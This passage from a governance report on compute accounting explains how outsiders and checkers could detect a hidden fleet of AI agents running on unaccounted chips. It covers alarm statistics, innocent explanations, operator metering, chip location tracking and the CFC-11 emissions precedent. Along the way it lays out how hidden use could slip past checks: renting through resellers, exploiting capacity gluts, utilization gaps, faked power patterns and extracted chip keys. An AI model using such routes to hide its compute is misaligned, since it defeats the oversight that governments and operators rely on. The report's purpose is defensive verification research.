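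Such signals are hard to read even when the transaction is public. When SpaceX cut its prices, outsiders knew the seller, the customer and the number of chips, but still disagreed about whether demand had weakened. Analysts connected the cut to reports that Anthropic might not renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, or roughly 50,000 H100e, the same amount of compute the million copies would use. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that the analyst firm New Street Research saw no collapse in demand and thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what its largest customers already paid. Elon Musk denied that Anthropic was leaving and said it might want another 10 gigawatts.

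### Who would notice

An operator is better placed than the market to notice missing capacity, because the hidden use is a larger share of its own fleet. The 50,000 H100e are 0.2 percent of the world's running chips, but they would have been 3 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 8 percent of SpaceXAI's. On a campus of 100,000 H100e, they would be half. An operator that is turning customers away also has a strong reason to find out why its chips are fully occupied.

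Smaller amounts of hidden use could still look like inefficiency. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's first warning came from a tool that monitored behavior, and there is no sign that anyone had noticed that chips were missing.

If the operator runs the secret project, it already knows where the capacity went and has chosen to bear the cost. Outsiders could look for low revenue per chip, but their estimates of the operator's chip fleet are rough, and they can't tell a secret project from ordinary research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month, so it is normal for a growing number of chips to earn no revenue.

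A provider loses nothing by renting chips to a hidden customer who pays the market price. The customer who would otherwise have rented them learns only that none are available. The provider may not know who the end user is either. SemiAnalysis reports that large cloud companies commonly lease capacity from smaller ones and resell it to AI developers, which puts another company between the chips' owner and their user.

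Scarcity makes large amounts of capacity harder to obtain quickly. Deals of 50 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to about 24,000 GB300s or 61,000 H100 equivalents, usually run for four or five years. In early 2026, a newcomer who wanted that much would have had to wait months or outbid an established customer, and to deal with a provider and perhaps its lenders, who could later tell an investigator what they knew. Scarcity therefore helps outside accounting mainly by creating witnesses and limiting how fast a hidden operation could grow by renting. It does little to help outsiders detect smaller amounts of hidden use.

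### If a glut follows

If supply overtakes demand, hidden use no longer displaces other customers. Suppose a tenth of the 23 million running H100e had no work. Those 2.3 million could run about 46 million copies with medium inputs, and prices would fall only slightly less than they otherwise would have. Data center owners with empty racks would also have more reason to accept a customer without asking many questions.

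Even a regional glut can weaken the argument that scarce capacity would expose hidden use. According to CafeF, new US limits on shipments of advanced chips and servers to some countries have contributed to surplus capacity in some markets, particularly in Asia. Export rules also keep that hardware from moving freely to where customers need it, so chips may sit idle elsewhere even during a shortage in the United States.

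Capacity is also still growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 can run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. On that estimate, a million hidden agents would use 0.6 to 3 percent of it. Whether any capacity is left over depends on demand.

Hidden use would be easier to detect from power draw if many chips were idle. When every data center runs at full load, a site that draws full power looks normal. In a glut, an operator that reported few customers but drew as much power as before would need to explain the discrepancy.

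## Checking an alarm: innocent causes, operators' records and a past case

When a residual crosses the alarm level, the accountant has to find out what caused it, and the cause will usually be innocent. If the test has a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 95 percent chance of detection, and one account in a hundred contains a hidden fleet large enough to detect, only about 16 percent of alarms would be real. If one account in ten contains such a fleet, about 68 percent would be. Nobody knows whether one in a hundred or one in ten is closer to the truth, so the accountant can't judge from an alarm alone how likely a hidden fleet is.

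### Ruling out innocent causes

An innocent cause can trigger an alarm only by making the estimate of observed compute too high or the estimate of explained compute too low. The causes below are ranked from most to least likely when accounting for the compute of one company or region. The ranking is a judgement, because outside efforts to account for AI chips are too new to have a record of false alarms.

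A product launch is the first thing to check. When a company releases a popular model, its legitimate use can jump far above the baseline, as Anthropic's did in early 2026. Launch dates are public, so the accountant can check whether the extra chips came into use at about the same time. A launch big enough to occupy 300,000 H100e should also have raised the company's revenue or user numbers, and the company probably had to lease capacity. If the accountant finds none of these signs, the launch is a poor explanation.

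A changed definition of tokens matters only if the accountant estimates use from token counts. If a company stops counting cached tokens, its published total falls, and an accountant who converts that total into chips will underestimate the compute its customers use. The effect can be as large as the 33-fold difference for the 50-step agent described earlier. A token total that jumps or drops on one date while power, revenue and user numbers continue as before suggests a new definition, which the company's footnotes may confirm.

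Sales figures also change after publication, as Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 did between January and May 2026. An accountant who subtracted January's estimate of known uses from May's total would find several million H100e unexplained, even though nobody had hidden them. The accountant can correct this by recalculating both figures with data from the same date, but only if they have kept a copy of every earlier estimate.

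Stockpiling creates a surplus when an accountant compares chips sold with chips in use. Buyers may order early because they expect a shortage or new export limits, or their chips may be waiting for a building to get power. Investigators can look for stockpiles using inventories in company accounts, deliveries in customs records, and electricity use, which is low in a building full of idle chips. In a worldwide account, stockpiling should be the first innocent cause considered, because uncertainty about how many chips have been installed is the largest measurement error. Finding chips in a warehouse shows that they are idle only for now, since their owner can install them anywhere later.

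If a developer rents chips through an unreported reseller, the chips seem to have no user, and the developer seems to have too few chips to serve its customers. A surplus and a deficit of similar size are a good clue that capacity was resold. Public companies often disclose large leases, and either party to the contract can confirm a lease.

Double counting can trigger an alarm only when it inflates observed compute. An accountant might count a server when its maker sells it and again when a customs record shows it crossing a border. Serial numbers would show that both records refer to the same server. Without them, the accountant can check whether the regional counts add up to more than the makers sold. Correcting a double count of known uses, by contrast, makes the unexplained residual larger.

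With so many possible explanations, an accountant can nearly always explain away a surplus. So each explanation should have to account for something besides the surplus, as a product launch does when revenue also rises. The accountant should also run the same checks in quarters without an alarm. An accountant who looks for mistakes only after an alarm will mostly find corrections that shrink the surplus, and could explain away a real hidden fleet.

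### An invented alarm of one million H100e

Every number in this example is invented. An accountant expects legitimate users in a region to run 6.0 million H100e but counts 7.0 million, leaving a residual of 1.0 million. The standard deviation of the residual is 0.5 million, so the alarm level is about 0.82 million (1.645 × 0.5), and the residual exceeds it.

| Check | Invented finding | Correction (million H100e) | Residual (million H100e) |
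|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Count exceeds expected use | | 1.00 |
| Product launch | A developer leased more capacity for a new model | Explained use +0.20 | 0.80 |
| Token definition | A company stopped counting cached tokens | Explained use +0.05 | 0.75 |
| Revised sales | A chip maker corrected its product mix | Observed compute −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Stockpiling | Inspectors found chips in warehouses | Observed compute −0.30 | 0.30 |
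| Resold capacity | A reseller confirmed a lease to a foreign developer | Explained use +0.10 | 0.20 |
| Double counting | The accountant had listed one fleet under two companies | Explained use −0.15 | 0.35 |

The residual fell below the alarm level after the first check. An accountant who stopped there would have closed the case because of one product launch, with 0.80 million H100e still unexplained. Further checks reduced the residual much more, but they also revealed the double counting, and correcting it raised the residual again.

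Suppose the checks also reduced the standard deviation to 0.3 million. The alarm level is then 0.49 million, and the remaining surplus of 0.35 million is below it. But a true surplus of up to about 0.84 million (0.35 + 0.49) would still be consistent with the count at the 95 percent level, enough to run roughly 17 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs. The accountant can report that the alarm has probably cleared, but can't rule out hidden compute.

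Outsiders can't investigate an alarm much further without the operator's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states acting alone can see the broad shape of each other's activities, such as investment in compute and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what the computers are doing.

### Compute accounting with operators' records

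Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as checking how much AI compute an operator used and confirming that declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. If an operator's chips ran for 7.2 million chip-hours in a month and its declared work accounts for nearly all of them, too few are left for a large secret project on those chips.

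Counting chip-hours is fairly easy. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when its chips are active, and cameras and tamper-evident seals can protect the meters. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. It is harder to work out how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken because, as Baker and colleagues explain, there is no simple way to determine a chip's rate of computation, even by measuring it physically. Depending on the job, the hardware and the software, a chip may do between less than 1 percent and around 90 percent of the arithmetic it is capable of. They describe three ways of dealing with this.

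Option A assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The result is sensitive to utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator spends them all on declared work at 40 percent utilization but the checker assumes 50 percent, the declared work accounts for only 5.8 million. The other 1.4 million look like 2,000 chips running secretly all month, though nothing is hidden. If the checker assumes 40 percent and the operator achieves 50 percent, declared work that appears to fill the cluster needs only 8,000 chips, and the other 2,000 could do something else without leaving a gap in the account.

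Baker and colleagues therefore want the checker to assume high utilization, which keeps hidden compute use from going undetected but causes more false alarms. To protect honest operators, they suggest estimating what utilization is achievable in practice and helping slower operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. Utilization of about 50 percent is already common in training. Achievable utilization could be harder to judge for serving, because chips that serve agents with long cached contexts spend much of their time moving data. An honest operator may therefore have low utilization that help would not raise.

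Option B estimates the number of operations from electricity use. The checker measures the power that chips draw, multiplies it by the operations they do per unit of energy, and adds up the result over time. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they do more operations than the declared work needs. The checker has to cap how much repetition it will accept. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so this option is better suited to checking a deployment than a training run.

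The conversion from energy to operations is uncertain because it depends on the type of work and the chip's clock speed, temperature and wear. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day. Metering a whole building takes only a few standard meters, but the checker then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip would be more precise but might require changing the server design. Even then, the checker may get only two possible counts of a chip's operations, one if it was training and another if it was serving.

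Option C uses the characteristic pattern of power draw and data traffic that a job produces over time. The checker counts the chip-hours whose pattern fits the declared work, without having to know the rate of computation. But the checker needs reference patterns, perhaps from running the same work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues want more research on whether an operator could fake the patterns. Scher and Thiergart think identifying work from power consumption alone would be difficult if a determined state tried to mislead the checker. Temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible, because the checker could then collect correctly labeled examples.

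The options can support each other. If an operator finds a better algorithm and exceeds the utilization the checker assumed under option A, the new algorithm may show up as an unfamiliar pattern under option C. All three require the checker to confirm that the declared work happened, for instance by rerunning a sample of it.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a test that doesn't depend on the rate of computation. As in the fingerprinting scheme described earlier, a device records the traffic leaving the operator's chips in a form that nobody can alter later. The checker then picks outputs at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts them. The better the prediction, the less output from undeclared work the traffic could contain. The test could be especially useful for detecting hidden inference, because a secret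 deployment has to send its output somewhere. So far the test is a design with a plan for a prototype.

### Why growth mostly drops out

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours a site uses each month with the work the operator declares for it. If an operator's business triples, both figures triple. The checker doesn't have to predict commercial demand, so a surge like Anthropic's would not set off an alarm. For the same reason, launches, changed token definitions and revised sales estimates don't affect the comparison.

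Growth still increases the amount of compute that could be missed, because the same percentage error covers more chips in a larger fleet. If the account had a relative error of 5 percent, the smallest detectable footprint in a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be about 290,000 H100e (3.29 × 5 percent × 1.74 million), compared with at least 930,000 for an outsider. An error of 1 percent would lower it to about 57,000 H100e, close to what a million copies with medium inputs would use. The checker must also keep revising its estimates of utilization and energy use as new chips and algorithms appear, which is harder in a fast-growing industry.

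The bigger gap is that an operator's records cover only the sites it has declared. To find undeclared ones, Baker and colleagues suggest relying partly on reports from the people a secret data center needs: builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and employees who handle its purchases and contracts. Whether they would report it depends on how many know enough to be suspicious and how loyal they are.

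### Tracking the chips

Chip tracking is a natural complement, because an undeclared site has to get its chips from somewhere. Scher and Thiergart's version first establishes where chips are at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then makes sure the chips stay in their recorded locations.

Inspectors could start with existing methods, which are to visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. A more automated method would have each chip prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than about 150 kilometers from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

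Such a registry would also quickly confirm or rule out several innocent causes, since it would show which chips are in storage and list each chip only once. Resale would still be a problem because a chip's location doesn't reveal its user.

Fast growth, which otherwise makes checking harder, would help a system that tracked only new chips. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up about 62 percent of it, and those less than two years old about 85 percent, so the system would soon cover most of the world's compute. Chips already sold would remain outside it unless inspectors found them or owners added a tracking device. These came to more than 30 million H100e by mid-2026 and could support a very large deployment for as long as they lasted.

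### The CFC-11 case

Outsiders have used accounting to detect a hidden industrial activity before, without access to anyone's records. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mostly in insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a global treaty, required countries to end its production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held more than a million tonnes, which was slowly leaking out, so emissions should have fallen as this stock shrank.

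Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Its concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast. They calculated from this that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year (standard deviation 5,000), or 25 ± 13 percent.

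By the standards used for chips, this was a moderate signal. The increase was 2.6 standard deviations, above the usual alarm level of 1.645 but below the 3.29 needed for reliable detection. A true increase of 2.6 standard deviations would trigger an alarm about 83 percent of the time. The researchers warned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase, which could leave as little as 1.3 standard deviations, too small for an alarm.

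They also used evidence other than the total. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had widened by 50 percent. Their simulations reproduced this change only when emissions increased. After 2012, concentrations of CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases. Air-flow calculations linked the samples with high concentrations to eastern Asia.

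The researchers then worked through the innocent causes:

- Air might have been mixing more slowly between the hemispheres. But other long-lived gases showed no such change.
- Old foam might have been leaking faster, for example because builders were demolishing more old buildings. But the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, and US emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014.
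- Factories might have made CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals. The researchers expected the amounts to be fairly small, and factories to capture most of the gas.

They concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

This took more than five years. Emissions rose after 2012, and the researchers submitted their paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018. Narrowing the search to a region took another year. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They found that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global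 increase. They found no significant increase elsewhere, but few stations were near other possible sources, so the rest remained untraced.

Investigations on the ground partly confirmed the atmospheric findings. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated in China straight after the first paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* puts the number of companies at 18. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Official inspections found only very small amounts of banned substances compared with what the atmospheric data implied, according to the German science news service idw, but arrests, seizures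 and demolitions followed.

CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to about their 2008–2012 level, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. They credit stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. Atmospheric measurements prompted the alarm and later showed that the response was working, even though inspectors never found production on the scale the measurements implied.

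### Why a falling baseline mattered

The treaty had cut reported production to almost zero, so researchers had to predict only how fast an old stock would leak, and everyone expected that rate to decline. Instead, emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, a quarter of the total. If legitimate emissions had been growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity did in the year to mid-2026, they would have increased by that much in less than three months. After five years they would have reached about 6.4 million tonnes a year, and the hidden source would have been 0.2 percent of that.

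CFC-11 emissions were also easier to detect because the atmosphere mixes the gas, so a few remote stations can measure the whole world's emissions. Chips don't release anything comparable. The closest AI equivalent to the falling baseline would be a site or fleet that its operator had agreed to shut down or hold at a fixed size, where any growth in power or chips would stand out.

The size of the estimated excess still depended on the baseline. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues compared actual emissions with those expected from a shrinking stock and put the excess for 2014–2018 at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year, well above the 13,000 they had found by comparing emissions with an earlier period. According to *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, uncertainty about how fast old equipment leaks and how long the gases last in the atmosphere has limited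 estimates of illicit emissions.

The treaty also allows companies to make some CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, so an unexpected emission can have a legal source. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that regulators must assess permitted sources thoroughly before judging compliance.

Some residuals remain unexplained. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* compares estimates of China's 2014 emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical. Two inventories of known uses gave about 5,000 and 7,000 tonnes, while two atmospheric studies gave about 18,000 and 27,000 tonnes. The gap is at least as large as the increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, and researchers couldn't check whether it had closed because nobody had produced a newer inventory.

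### Acting on ambiguous findings

An accountant will often have a residual that is too large to ignore but too small to prove anything. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses for checkers working under an international agreement.

The mildest response to an unexplained alarm is to ask for clarification. Arms control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for this, so that governments can discuss an odd finding before it becomes a public dispute. If the answer isn't good enough, the checker can investigate the site, company or group of employees more intensively, for instance by inspecting more chips or interviewing more staff. Operators would rather avoid this scrutiny, which gives them a reason to keep their records in order. The checker could then ask for more intrusive access, up to reading the operator's code. In an emergency, it could demand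 that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Finally, governments could impose a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that nobody can get away with a large violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones.

How far to go depends on how likely the violation is and what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent operator and *M* the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile when:

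p > F ÷ (F + M)

If acting on a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as ignoring a real one, acting makes sense once the probability that the alarm is real passes 9 percent, and if the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Asking a question takes little effort, so it makes sense even for a weak alarm, but switching off chips is expensive. At the April 2026 rental price for a B200, a million H100e bring in about $47 million a day, so pausing all 7 million in the invented region for a week would cost about $2.3 billion.

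Intermediate checks matter because they change *p*, the probability that an alarm is real. With one hidden fleet per hundred accounts, an alarm is real 16 percent of the time. Suppose a focused investigation confirms 90 percent of real cases and wrongly confirms 10 percent of innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the alarm's. A confirmed alarm would then be real about 63 percent of the time. Partial penalties are hard to justify before such an investigation, because about five in six would fall on innocent operators.

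A false accusation also does harm that is hard to express in money. Investigators may learn trade secrets, and other operators may become less willing to share records. Between rival states, a false accusation could discredit later accurate ones. The CFC-11 researchers were careful to attribute to eastern China only the share of the increase that their measurements supported, and the 2021 results suggest that other regions also contributed to the later decline.

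Without an agreement, an accountant can ask questions and publish findings but can't compel anyone to answer. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear safeguards, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation. A company with no such obligation may refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, so its refusal is much weaker evidence.

A missed case can keep doing harm after it ends. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says that early reporting and action may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Even so, Montzka and colleagues estimate that by 2020 unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock in foam, which will keep leaking for many years.

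A hidden AI fleet of fixed size also becomes harder to detect over time, so an accountant who can't resolve an alarm should start asking questions immediately and carry the remaining residual into the next quarter's cumulative test.
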